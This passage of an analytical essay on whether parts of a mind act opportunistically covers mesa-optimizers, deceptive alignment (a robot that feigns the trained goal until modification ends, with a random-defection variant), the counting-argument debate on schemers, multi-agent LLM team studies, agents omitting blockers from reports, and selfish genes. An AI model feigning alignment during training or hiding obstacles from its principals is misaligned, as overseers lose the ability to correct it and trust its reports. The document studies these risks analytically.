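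With one situation, training prepares nearly everything in advance, but with 20, the best system relies entirely on its own search. The effect is probably weaker in practice than in this theoretical model, because real situations have a lot in common and one prepared response can often serve many of them.

A preference for simple models can also favour a mesa-optimizer, because a general method for solving mazes may take less space to describe than every turn in one long maze. Memory helps too, since a model can then build on earlier steps. Tasks that involve predicting people may also favour a mesa-optimizer, because people often search for ways to reach their goals. Narrow tasks and penalties for slow computation make one less likely. Training must also be able to reach the mesa-optimizer by small improvements, which is difficult if a partial search algorithm is no better than none.

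These are hypotheses. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues offered theory instead of examples because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems. Whether trained networks contain searches is a separate empirical question.

### When the wrong goal leads to deception

The agent that seeks red things doesn't hide anything. It goes to red things during training and afterwards, and its designers misunderstand it because the doors are red. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term deceptive alignment for a mesa-optimizer that pursues the base objective only to avoid modification. They list three conditions for it:

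1. The model's objective extends beyond the next update to its parameters, so it matters to the model what later versions of itself do.
2. The model understands that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

They illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B in either of those runs, training permanently changes its objective to A.

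| Strategy | First two runs | Last three runs | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B immediately | B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Go to A until training ends | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

A robot that knows all this can best achieve its own objective by behaving perfectly during training. If it cared only about the current run, it would go straight to B and training would correct it. If it didn't know about the modification, it would have no reason to wait. And if it expected training to last forever, it would gain nothing by waiting.

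The robot can deceive without knowing when training has ended. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even if it can't tell which run it is in, it can choose at random. If it tossed a coin before each run to decide whether to go to B, it would get there 1.125 times on average, slightly more than if it went immediately.

The four questions from Williamson's definition distinguish these cases. For the maze agent and the robot, the "whole" is the project they share with their designers.

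| Case | Different objective? | Unchecked discretion? | Gain at the whole's expense? | Misrepresentation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase part that takes up two bedrooms | Yes | Yes, until another part checks the plan | Yes | No |
| Maze agent that seeks red things | Yes | Yes, after training | Yes, if the doors are blue | No |
| Robot that goes to A until training ends | Yes | Yes, after training | Yes | Yes |

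Only the deceptive robot meets Williamson's definition. It meets the strict reading of "calculated" too, because it works out that good behaviour will mislead the training process. The acting part of the heating system would also qualify if it warmed the sensor to create a false belief, but not if it had only learned that warming the sensor earns points.

### A whole model with the wrong goal, or one part of it

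But the robot is a whole agent, and its designers are outside it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that "mesa-optimizer" does not mean a subsystem or subagent. In deep learning, they write, it is a neural network that carries out some optimization process. Deceptive alignment in their sense therefore resembles an employee deceiving an employer, not a memory deceiving the rest of the mind.

The two ideas are easy to confuse because Demski and Garrabrant use the same word when they discuss adversaries inside an agent. Their imaginary agent does its own searching while it thinks, and it may find another optimizer and run it as a subroutine. That optimizer would be part of the agent. In ordinary training, the training program does the searching, and that program is not part of the finished model.

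The maze agent can illustrate both claims. Suppose one part of it draws a map and another plans a route to whatever the map labels as a door. In the new maze, the agent walks to a red chair. If the whole agent seeks red things, the map may label the chair correctly, and the planner will choose it anyway. If only the mapping part favours red things, it will label the chair as a door, and the planner will be trying to reach a door. Correcting the label would change the route only in the second case. Even then, the false label might simply be a mistake. To show opportunism, a researcher would need evidence that the mapping part also promotes visits to red things in other ways, and that it misleads the planner in order to do so.

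A model with the wrong goal is thus weak evidence for an opportunistic part, because all its parts could be working together towards red furniture. The shared-loss argument also applies more strongly to the parts, because ordinary training adjusts the mapmaker and the planner together for the same result. The case for rogue parts is stronger when a system creates other agents while it works and gives each a separate task, since the agents may receive no shared correction.

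### Are the parts agents, and could they do much harm?

Demski and Garrabrant concede that it is "not particularly realistic" to treat the belief-forming and acting parts as separate agents with their own goals. Garrabrant added in the comments that he thought a system was much more likely to go wrong in some random direction than because a designed part became too powerful and pursued exactly what its programmers had specified. Their example therefore shows what could happen between two agents that share a body, but not that minds usually contain such agents.

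Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a similar point in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They deny that a trained network will normally have a "goal slot", a separate place for its goal that training could fill with something else without changing the machinery for achieving goals. They argue that a machine able to pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present one, and that networks usually do better when training adapts the whole network to a particular task. They also point out that the brain's language areas don't pretend to process language in pursuit of a hidden objective.

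This makes neatly separate inner agents less likely, but a part can have an independent interest without a goal slot. People don't obviously have goal slots either, yet some deceive their employers to serve their own interests.

The blogger nostalgebraist, who builds machine learning models at work, raised a more practical objection in the comments. One of those models can only choose which items from a list to show a user. nostalgebraist argued that if a superhuman intelligence replaced it but had the same narrow output channel, not much could go wrong. Manheim replied that designers still can't give a subsystem the full objective, however clever or stupid it is, so it may choose the wrong items.

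Both points seem right, because nostalgebraist was discussing how much harm a part can do and Manheim was discussing whether it will do the right thing. But a narrow channel offers less protection inside a mind if other parts act on what comes through it. The heating system's sensor sends only a single number, yet a wrong reading can leave the house cold.

### The dispute over counting arguments

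*The Inner Alignment Problem* relies partly on counting to explain why training might produce the wrong goal. If many objectives fit the training data equally well, and only a few of them match the base objective everywhere, then most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have the wrong objective. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a similar argument about schemers, which are deceptive models that behave well only for strategic reasons. On this argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

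Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. A huge number of functions get those 992 right, and almost all of them get most of the rest wrong. Yet the network learned to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't assume training picks at random from all the functions that fit the training data, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

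Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper, and other critics answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training chooses a network's parameters, and many parameter settings can produce the same function. Simple functions generally have more of these settings. By analogy, if programs are 20 bits long, a rule that needs only 5 bits leaves 15 free, so 32,768 programs carry it out, while a rule that needs 15 bits has 32. Counting programs therefore favours the simple rule for addition over a long list of unrelated answers, and correctly predicts that the network will generalise. But it doesn't follow that the simplest goal is the one the designers wanted.

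This defends the counting argument against the arithmetic example, but it makes the count much harder, because someone would have to estimate how many parameter settings produce a schemer and how easily training reaches them. Belrose and Pope think the known tendencies of networks make scheming less likely. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that training is over.

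*You Are What You Eat* (2025) reaches a more worrying conclusion about the same kind of tendency, called inductive bias. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so training may settle on a simpler pattern even when the data point to only one correct behaviour.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay raised, gives some support to both sides. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Training had produced the wrong goal, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem without the researchers having to rule out each of the other possible goals. However, the agent was far too simple to scheme, so this doesn't show that a few varied examples would correct a model that was hiding its goal.

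*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In the puzzle, a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line is drawn across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose the line. The author accepts that counting gives some evidence about AI goals, but thinks it should carry less weight the further it is from how training works.

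Counting possible goals seems to give a reason not to assume that training will find the intended one, but it can't show how likely training is to miss it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates the chance that training produces undesirable long-term goals as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on inductive biases and on how people use the system. All these estimates concern whole models, and nobody in this dispute has counted the possible goals of a memory module.

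### Limiting what a subprocess can do

Shah objected more broadly to *Subsystem Alignment*, arguing that a part needn't pursue a subgoal without limit. When he writes a blog post, he tries to write a good one without constantly asking how it serves his other goals, but he doesn't recheck every word or make each sentence as informative as possible. A subgoal can come with a time limit, a restricted set of actions, or a rule to use only normal strategies.

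These limits would prevent much harm. A designer could give the staircase part an hour, a fixed floor area and a catalogue of standard designs. A time limit may also remove the first condition for deceptive alignment, because a part whose objective expires with the task has no reason to protect its future. But the designer has to impose the limits successfully, and a search that returns an unintended optimizer may return one that lacks them.

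*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025) suggests that subgoals naturally come with some limits. Someone who needs cocoa powder for a cake won't smash the eggs while getting it, because the cake needs eggs too. A chef who bakes a cake for the good of a restaurant leaves the other chefs clean plates and counter space, and puts the eggs where they can find them. A critic replied that this works because the chefs already share a final goal. The reply is persuasive, since a chef who cared only about cakes would have no reason to leave any eggs.

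Another commenter imagined a single AI that coordinates its robots through internal prices for things like iron ore and robot time. It could put a price on any side effect it noticed, and private information wouldn't be a problem because one mind would do all the calculations. This resembles Coase's comparison of firms and markets, but it assumes that the parts report honestly, which is the point in dispute.

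More recent writers distinguish managed subprocesses from unmanaged ones, with many degrees in between. A managed subprocess works on a defined task, and its parent process can block some of its options, inspect it, change it or stop it. An unmanaged subprocess pursues its goal by any means it can find and resists interference. If a traveller cancels a trip to Lisbon, a managed hotel-booking process stops, but an unmanaged one might keep making reservations or hide the cancellation from the rest of the program.

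Restrictions that exclude a few harmful plans often exclude many useful ones. For example, a booking process that isn't allowed to contact hotels can't ask for a late check-in. The alternative to close management is to select subprocesses that are honest and cooperative without supervision, and then give them more freedom. This would bring a mind close to Williamson's world of promise, but a deceptive subprocess would also behave honestly during selection.

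## Whether parts that share one goal still need a hierarchy

Parts with one goal still have to exchange information, and a hierarchy is one way to do that. Whether it is the most efficient way depends on how much time and effort it takes to send messages, read them and learn things. Economists have studied these demands with formal models, and researchers have recently begun to measure them in groups of AI agents.

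### A tray with two hands

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory to study how people with one goal work together. Williamson grouped it with Ashby's account of the brain. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. All members of a team receive the same payoff.

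Suppose someone is carrying a tray of glasses through a cluttered room, and a separate part of the brain controls each hand. The obstacles on the left make some height best for the left hand. Call this height *θ*₁, measured from the usual carrying position, and call the best height for the right hand *θ*₂. Each varies with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and neither gives any clue to the other. The parts choose the actual heights, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and both want to minimise the same loss:

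(*a*₁ − *θ*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *θ*₂)² + *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)²

The first two terms grow when a hand is off its own best height. The last term grows when the tray tilts, and *c* sets how heavily the tilt counts.

If the left part has only *θ*₁, its best estimate of the right hand's height is the usual height, 0. Raising the left hand slightly then changes the expected loss at a rate of 2(*a*₁ − *θ*₁) + 2*ca*₁. This is zero when *a*₁ = *θ*₁/(1 + *c*), so with *c* = 1 each hand moves half as far as its own obstacles require. On average, the missed heights add 2*c*²/(1 + *c*)² to the loss and the tilt adds 2*c*/(1 + *c*)², for a total of 2*c*/(1 + *c*).

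If both parts know both numbers, they can keep the middle of the tray at the average of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ and reduce the difference between the hands to (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)/(1 + 2*c*). The expected loss falls to 2*c*/(1 + 2*c*).

For example, let *θ*₁ be 2, *θ*₂ be −1 and *c* be 1. Acting apart, the parts choose heights of 1 and −0.5, and the loss is 1 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 3.5. With both numbers, they choose 1 and 0, and the loss is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Over many trips, the average losses are:

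| Arrangement | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part ignores the tilt | 0.200 | 2.000 | 20.000 |
| Each part allows for the tilt but knows only its own number | 0.182 | 1.000 | 1.818 |
| One part also learns the other's number | 0.174 | 0.833 | 1.385 |
| Both parts know both numbers | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.952 |

With *c* = 1, sharing both numbers cuts the loss from 1 to 2/3, so it is worth doing if the sharing itself adds less than 1/3 to the loss. Telling only one part gives half the benefit. But the largest reduction, from 2 to 1, comes from a rule that both parts follow from the start, with no messages during the trip. When tilting hardly matters, sharing reduces the loss so little that the parts might as well act alone.

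None of this requires a part in charge. Each part could send its number to the other, and both would work out the same pair of heights. A third part could instead act as a center, collecting the numbers and sending back orders, with the same result. For two parts, swapping takes two messages and using a center takes four. For *n* parts, swapping takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, while reporting to a center and receiving orders takes 2*n*. The two methods therefore tie at three parts, and the center needs fewer messages with more than three. At 100 parts, using a center reduces the count from 9,900 messages to 200.

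A center needn't give orders, either. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, studied teams that divide resources by exchanging messages about prices and demands, and that must decide before the exchange has reached the ideal allocation. A center can also make some decisions and leave the rest to others. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, included an arrangement in which a resource manager has full information, while each process manager makes a local decision using only local information.

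In a footnote, Hodgson expects two parties with one objective to need minimal governance, which fits the tray well. Williamson made a broader claim in a 1999 paper that Hodgson quotes. He argued that without opportunism, every group would pursue its objective with full commitment and adopt the same cost-effective practices, whatever form it started from. Team theory is compatible with this, since teams that face the same costs should all choose the same arrangement. But that arrangement could be a hierarchy, so Williamson's argument shows only that the differences between honest groups would disappear, not that their hierarchies would.

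The theory also assumes the shared goal without explaining where it comes from. *Incentives in Teams* considers an organisation whose payoff reflects only the goals of its head. The other members need some reason to serve those goals, and without one, they may act opportunistically.

### When a center is cheaper

Counting messages leaves out the time people need to absorb them, which Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) take into account in *The Firm as a Communication Network*. People who specialise in one kind of information process it faster, but someone then has to combine their results.

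Suppose ten analysts each follow one country, and each writes a summary that takes ten minutes to read. If everyone reads everyone else's, the reading takes 900 minutes in total. If only one of them does, it takes 90, and that person can then decide for the group. This is roughly why Bolton and Dewatripont find that efficient networks involve centralisation. They also find that people delegate to subordinates only when they are overloaded, which makes sense because every handover creates something else to read. In an earlier summary of the work, Bolton and Dewatripont add that a firm can save effort by restricting access to some of its members. Here, a rule about who may contact whom serves only to protect people's time, though it can look like a sign of distrust.

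In Luis Garicano's model, published in 2000, workers reduce the total time spent learning by solving the common problems themselves and passing the rare ones to someone who knows more. At an airline help desk with 20 clerks, for example, one day of training might cover 90% of calls, and the rest might require another 50 days. Training every clerk fully would take 1,020 days. Training each clerk for one day and adding one expert with the full 51 days of training would take 71, but one call in ten would then occupy two people. The clerks should pass on more calls if explaining a problem to the expert becomes quicker, and handle more themselves if training becomes shorter.

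This is close to Demsetz's idea that direction replaces teaching, but here the clerks start the communication. The expert hears only about the calls they can't handle and doesn't need to watch them work.

Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, applied a later version of the model to the earnings and organisation of American lawyers. They estimated that working in hierarchies raises the industry's output by at least 30%, because lawyers can use other people's time to apply their knowledge. The data were generally consistent with the model's main predictions, but the 30% estimate comes from fitting the model to the data, so its accuracy depends on the model's.

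Neither explanation depends on anyone cheating, so both could apply to a mind whose parts are completely loyal. But Garicano's arrangement relies on clerks recognising which calls are too hard for them. A clerk who is confidently wrong, as the travel program's memory module was about "latest", won't pass the call to the expert, so even a perfectly honest hierarchy needs some checking.

### Teams of AI agents with one task

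AI agents have no salaries or careers to protect, and a researcher can give all of them the same task. This makes them convenient for testing what a hierarchy is still needed for when its members share a task.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans research and sends subagents to search for different parts of the answer at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. In early versions, the lead agent's instructions were too vague. When it asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent now has to give each subagent a clear objective and boundaries.

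The 90.2% gain doesn't isolate the effect of having a leader, because a team also reads much more than one agent does. Anthropic found that the number of tokens (word fragments) used explained 80% of the variation in performance on a web-browsing test. A single agent allowed to use more tokens might have closed much of the gap.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, dealt with this by giving every arrangement a similar computing budget and the same tools and instructions. They tried 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The tasks included financial analysis, programming, web browsing and planning in Minecraft.

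| Arrangement | How it works | Average success | Extra turns compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | None |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers | 37.0% | 58% |
| Decentralized | Agents debate with each other | 47.7% | 263% |
| Centralized | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 285% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 515% |

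Agents that couldn't communicate did clearly worse. Among those that could, an orchestrator made little difference on average, as the tray example would suggest. A single agent did about as well as any of the teams, presumably because every step of its work could use the same memory.

The averages combine very different results from different tasks. In financial analysis, the success rate rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% with an orchestrator and 60.9% with debate. One agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, without waiting for the others. In the Minecraft tasks, the success rate fell from 56.8% for one agent to 28.2% with an orchestrator and 33.2% with debate.

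Kim and colleagues show why with the example of making a stone wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the work. The agents had almost no private information to share, but the team still spent resources on communication.

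An orchestrator seemed to help with checking. Agents overlooked something they had already established in 8.3% of cases under an orchestrator, 11.2% in debating teams and 24.1% when they worked independently. Misread messages and clashes over tasks affected 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator and 3.2% with debate, but 12.4% in hybrid teams, where agents had to respond to both an orchestrator and each other.

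Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralized ones. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, so they don't mean that independent teams got 17 times as many answers wrong. The teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Error amplification by itself didn't significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

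In centralized teams on the browsing test, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one, for all three companies' models. This fits poorly with Garicano's picture, in which the most knowledgeable member is at the top. That arrangement makes sense when hard cases are rare, but subagents doing web research probably meet them all the time.

The best-supported finding was that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's problems. The main experiments used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the strongest available. Newer models will have passed that level on more of these tasks, so teams of agents may now help with fewer of them.

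More recent designs fall between central and decentralized control. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats these as the two ends of a range, along which a designer chooses how finely to divide the work and where to send each piece.

### Why the teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 records of seven multi-agent systems at work. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types, which form three groups:

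| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions and poor system design | 44.2% | Departing from the task, repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Poor coordination between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, ignoring a colleague |
| Poor checking | 23.5% | Stopping too early, approving bad work |

About three-quarters of the failures came from instructions, design or coordination. The type closest to opportunism, withholding information, accounted for 0.85%. Even withholding information needn't involve a motive. In one example, a supervisor told an agent to log in with an email address. The agent had read that the login required a phone number, but it tried the email address without mentioning the problem. It had nothing obvious to gain from the failed login.

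The remedies were ones that would help even if every agent were honest. In ChatDev, a system whose agents play the employees of a software company, clearer role instructions raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a redesigned workflow with more checking raised it by 15.6 points.

These shares are approximate, because it is often hard to say why a team failed. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing such systems, three additional AI models judged failures from the team's final response and the correct answer, and they disagreed about the detailed causes. A judge that sees the whole record has more evidence, but it still sees only what the agents did. The record might show that an agent ignored a colleague without showing that it did so to promote some aim of its own.

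*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that fail "incompetently", because they are unreliable, from agents that fail "competently", because they skilfully pursue individual goals that conflict with the group's. Most of the failures Cemri and colleagues found look like the incompetent kind.

Teams can also fail after sharing everything they know. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined teams that estimated the probabilities of events. In one case, an agent with the correct minority view gave it up after its peers criticised it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. A third team, which was supposed to reach a consensus, settled near the midpoint of its members' opinions. The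 tray example assumes that each part makes the best possible use of whatever it hears, but these cases, though only single ones, show that real agents may throw good information away. A chain of command could make this worse or better, depending on who is right.

### Reports that leave out obstacles

A subordinate who can't finish a job and doesn't say so defeats the purpose of Garicano's hierarchy, whatever the reason. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. However, they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so they hadn't become worse behaved in general.

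Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up sales from twelve monthly files, and the June file is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports the total. Its arithmetic is correct, but the manager will assume the total includes June.

The omission looks a good deal like opportunism, but opportunism also requires an interest, and the omission alone doesn't show that the agent has one. Williamson's 1985 definition, as Hodgson quotes it, includes "incomplete or distorted disclosure of information", and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". But the agent may have learned to write reports that look complete, or lost track of the missing file by the time it wrote the report. It may also be hiding a failure in order to protect its score. The omission is enough to answer two of the four questions to put to a part, those about discretion and misrepresentation,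 but not whether the agent has a different objective or gains anything.

OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This slightly favours the innocent explanations, although an employee with something to hide may also admit it when asked directly. A better test would keep the missing file the same and vary what the agent stands to lose by mentioning it. If the omissions became more common when the agent had more to lose, and took new forms after the instructions changed, a hidden interest would be much more plausible.

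### How far a team of agents resembles one mind

The agents in these teams can ask about the overall task, but a memory module can't, so the parts of a mind may depend more on direction than the agents do.

On the other hand, agents have to put what they know into words to share it, while the parts of a neural network pass each other numbers, and training adjusts sender and receiver together. Most teams of agents have no such joint training, so unclear instructions probably cause a larger share of the problems in a team than in a single network. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might eventually share their internal activity directly, which would make a team more like one mind and could change the drawbacks they measured.

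Agents given the same task also don't necessarily share one payoff. The tray example assumes that both parts care only about the shared loss. But an agent has whatever tendencies it acquired in training, which may include a habit of making its own work look finished. Copies of one model often share blind spots, so they may be worse at checking each other than people with different backgrounds.

The constraints that favor a center may also differ inside a mind. An analyst reads one summary at a time, but a unit in a neural network can receive signals from thousands of others at once, so gathering information in one place saves less time. In a brain, long connections take up space and use energy, so arrangements with fewer of them have an advantage, whether or not any part is in charge.

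## Whether a part can be opportunistic without intentions: genes, cells and neurons

A gene has no beliefs or plans, so it can't make the "calculated efforts to mislead" in Williamson's definition of opportunism. Yet selection alone can spread some genes through a population even though they harm the animals that carry them. A part of a mind might similarly come to work against the whole without having a mind of its own.

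### How a harmful gene can spread

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, normally puts each copy into half of the sperm or eggs. In meiotic drive, one copy gets into more than half.

Suppose a rare driver gets into a proportion *k* of its carriers' sperm and eggs, and carriers have *w* times as many offspring as other animals. In a population of constant size, an ordinary animal leaves two offspring on average, because every offspring has two parents. A carrier leaves 2*w*, and a proportion *k* of these inherit the driver. Each copy of the driver therefore leaves 2*kw* copies in the next generation, and the driver spreads if

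2*kw* > 1

If *k* is 0.9 and *w* is 0.7, carriers have 30% fewer offspring (1.4 instead of 2), but 1.26 of the 1.4 inherit the driver. While the driver is rare, it therefore becomes 26% more common each generation, and about ten times as common after ten generations.

With fair inheritance, *k* is 0.5 and the condition becomes *w* > 1, so a gene can spread only by helping its carriers. A shared loss links the success of a neural network's parts to that of the whole in much the same way. Drive breaks the link between a gene's success and that of its carriers. At *k* = 0.9, a driver can spread while reducing its carriers' offspring by up to 44%.

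Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled a driver that harms an animal as much in one copy as in two. If nothing suppresses the driver, it eventually displaces its rival completely. Every animal then bears the harm, and the driver gains nothing more because it has no rival left to displace.

### A driver in house mice

Some house mice carry the *t* haplotype, a block of linked genes that takes up a third of one chromosome. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, the block works by poison and antidote, and only sperm without the block lose their ability to swim properly.

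Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, measured the effect in laboratory descendants of wild Swiss mice:

| Parent carrying the *t* haplotype | Offspring tested | Share that inherited it |
|---|---|---|
| Father only | 175 | 89.7% |
| Mother only | 203 | 51.8% |

The haplotype therefore drives only through males. If half the carriers are male and carriers are otherwise as fertile as other mice, each copy of a rare *t* haplotype would leave about 1.4 copies in the next generation.

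The harm occurs when two carriers mate, because embryos that inherit a copy from each parent die before birth. Lindholm and colleagues found that litters from these matings were about 40% smaller, with roughly four pups instead of seven. As the haplotype becomes more common, carriers mate with each other more often, and the embryo deaths limit its spread. Some earlier studies also found that carriers were less fertile with non-carriers, which would lower the figure of 1.4.

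Known drivers may make drive seem more harmful than it usually is. A harmless driver would spread quickly to the whole population, leaving biologists no ordinary copy to compare it with.

### The parliament of genes

Animals seem well designed to survive and reproduce, even though drive can benefit a gene so much. One reason is that meiosis usually gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. Another is that other genes can suppress a driver.

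The biologist Egbert Leigh proposed in 1971 that a "parliament of genes" keeps selfish genes in check. A gene on a different chromosome from the driver with *k* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.7 gains nothing from the drive, but in a carrier it shares the 30% loss of offspring. If a mutation lets this gene switch the driver off but reduces offspring by 1%, carriers with the mutation lose 1% instead of 30%, so the mutation spreads. Nearly every other gene is in the same position, and a suppressor could arise at any of them. Leigh called the few genes that gain a cabal and the rest the commonwealth.

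Scott and West tested this idea with models of genes that gain by distorting a trait, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. A gene that suppresses the distortion spreads when it harms the animal less than the distortion does. A weak distorter may therefore survive, but it does little damage. Selection also tends to favour stronger distorters, until the damage is large enough for a suppressor to spread.

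They also calculated how much distortion remains if new distorters and suppressors keep appearing. If a fraction *θ* of the genome belongs to the cabal, and both kinds of mutation are equally likely per gene, the average distortion is about *θ*/(1 − *θ*) of what an unsuppressed distorter would cause. In women, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4% of the genome, so about 4% of the distortion would remain. For genes on a fruit fly's Y chromosome, which would gain from a surplus of sons, the figure is about 0.1%.

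These figures don't apply directly to the *t* haplotype, which gains by disabling rival sperm rather than by distorting a trait. It also persists in mice, although it is probably more than a million years old. Lindholm and colleagues found signs that carrier females reduce its advantage, but nobody had previously found a gene that does so in wild mice. The parliament of genes seems to be more effective against *Segregation Distorter*, a fruit-fly driver that also kills rival sperm. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 strains from a natural population and found that suppressors were widespread.

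A suppressor can be selfish too. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a yeast gene that imitates the driver's antidote and protects only the spores that inherit the gene. The poison still kills the other spores, so the suppressor gains an advantage of its own. In fruit flies, by contrast, a gene called *Nmy* silences a driver and so restores fair inheritance even for sperm that don't inherit *Nmy*.

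None of this is a hierarchy in which some parts have authority to direct others and settle disputes. *Nmy* has no general power over other genes, and the majority of genes tends to prevail without any collective decision, because it offers more places for a useful mutation to arise. Fair meiosis and suppressors are closer to the termination payment and the arbitrator in Williamson's bracket example, which protected the supplier without giving it a boss. Genomes do contain something more like a chain of command, since some genes switch many others on and off as a body develops, but its main function is coordination.

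The example of genes therefore supports Williamson's view that a whole needs safeguards when its parts can gain at its expense. It gives less support to the idea that those safeguards must be hierarchical.

### When a gene can be said to have a goal

Biologists disagree about whether to describe genes as if they had intentions. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, quote the geneticist Brian Charlesworth, who complained that genes don't "want" anything and that evolution is a mechanical change in how common they are. Richard Dawkins, who popularised the idea of the selfish gene, allowed such language if biologists could translate it back into respectable terms. Ågren and Patten recommend using it to think of hypotheses and then testing them with formal models. Gardner (2019) defends it on similar grounds, noting that people solve many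 logical problems more easily when the problems are about agents with goals.

For a driver, "the gene is trying to spread" means that 2*kw* is greater than 1, which does not require the gene to want anything.

The philosopher Samir Okasha set a stricter test in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review, Okasha gives three grounds for treating something that evolved as an agent: its behaviour is directed at a goal, it responds flexibly to its surroundings, or it has adaptations, which are traits that evolved because they helped it. Genes have adaptations but don't meet the other two criteria.

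An organism must also have unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of male fruit flies with an X chromosome that destroys all their Y-bearing sperm. Their mating behaviour helps them reproduce, but losing half their sperm doesn't. The loss makes sense only because it benefits the X chromosome, so a biologist who assumed that all of the fly's traits served the fly would never understand it.

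Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, so it can't tell us exactly when to stop explaining a trait by the goals of the whole organism. Some plants can't make pollen because of genes in their mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of their cells. Okasha would explain this by the goals of those genes, but one could also say that the plant tolerates a part that works badly. Wilson thinks we should attribute goals to genes only when we have to.

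This is a sensible rule for minds too. Before saying that a memory module has an interest of its own, a researcher should check whether its behavior could also be explained as a contribution to the whole, or as a simple fault. The fly's X chromosome passes this check because the loss of sperm harms the fly and spreads the chromosome. The travel program's memory module fails it because the module gained nothing from its mistake.

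### Genes from two parents in one person

The biologist David Haig applied this kind of reasoning to conflict within a person. Some genes act differently depending on which parent they came from, because of chemical marks placed on the DNA in the mother's ovaries or the father's testes. In *Kinship asymmetries and the divided self*, Haig argues that this genomic imprinting reflects an evolutionary conflict between genes from the mother and genes from the father.

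Edge's *Genomic Imprinting* gives Haig's example of a man who could die to save three half-brothers, who share his mother but have different fathers. Any gene he got from his mother has a one-in-two chance of being in each half-brother, so his death would save 1.5 copies on average and lose one. It would save no copies of a gene from his father. If a gene's effects didn't depend on its origin, his death would save 0.75 copies on average, less than the one lost, so selection would not favour the sacrifice.

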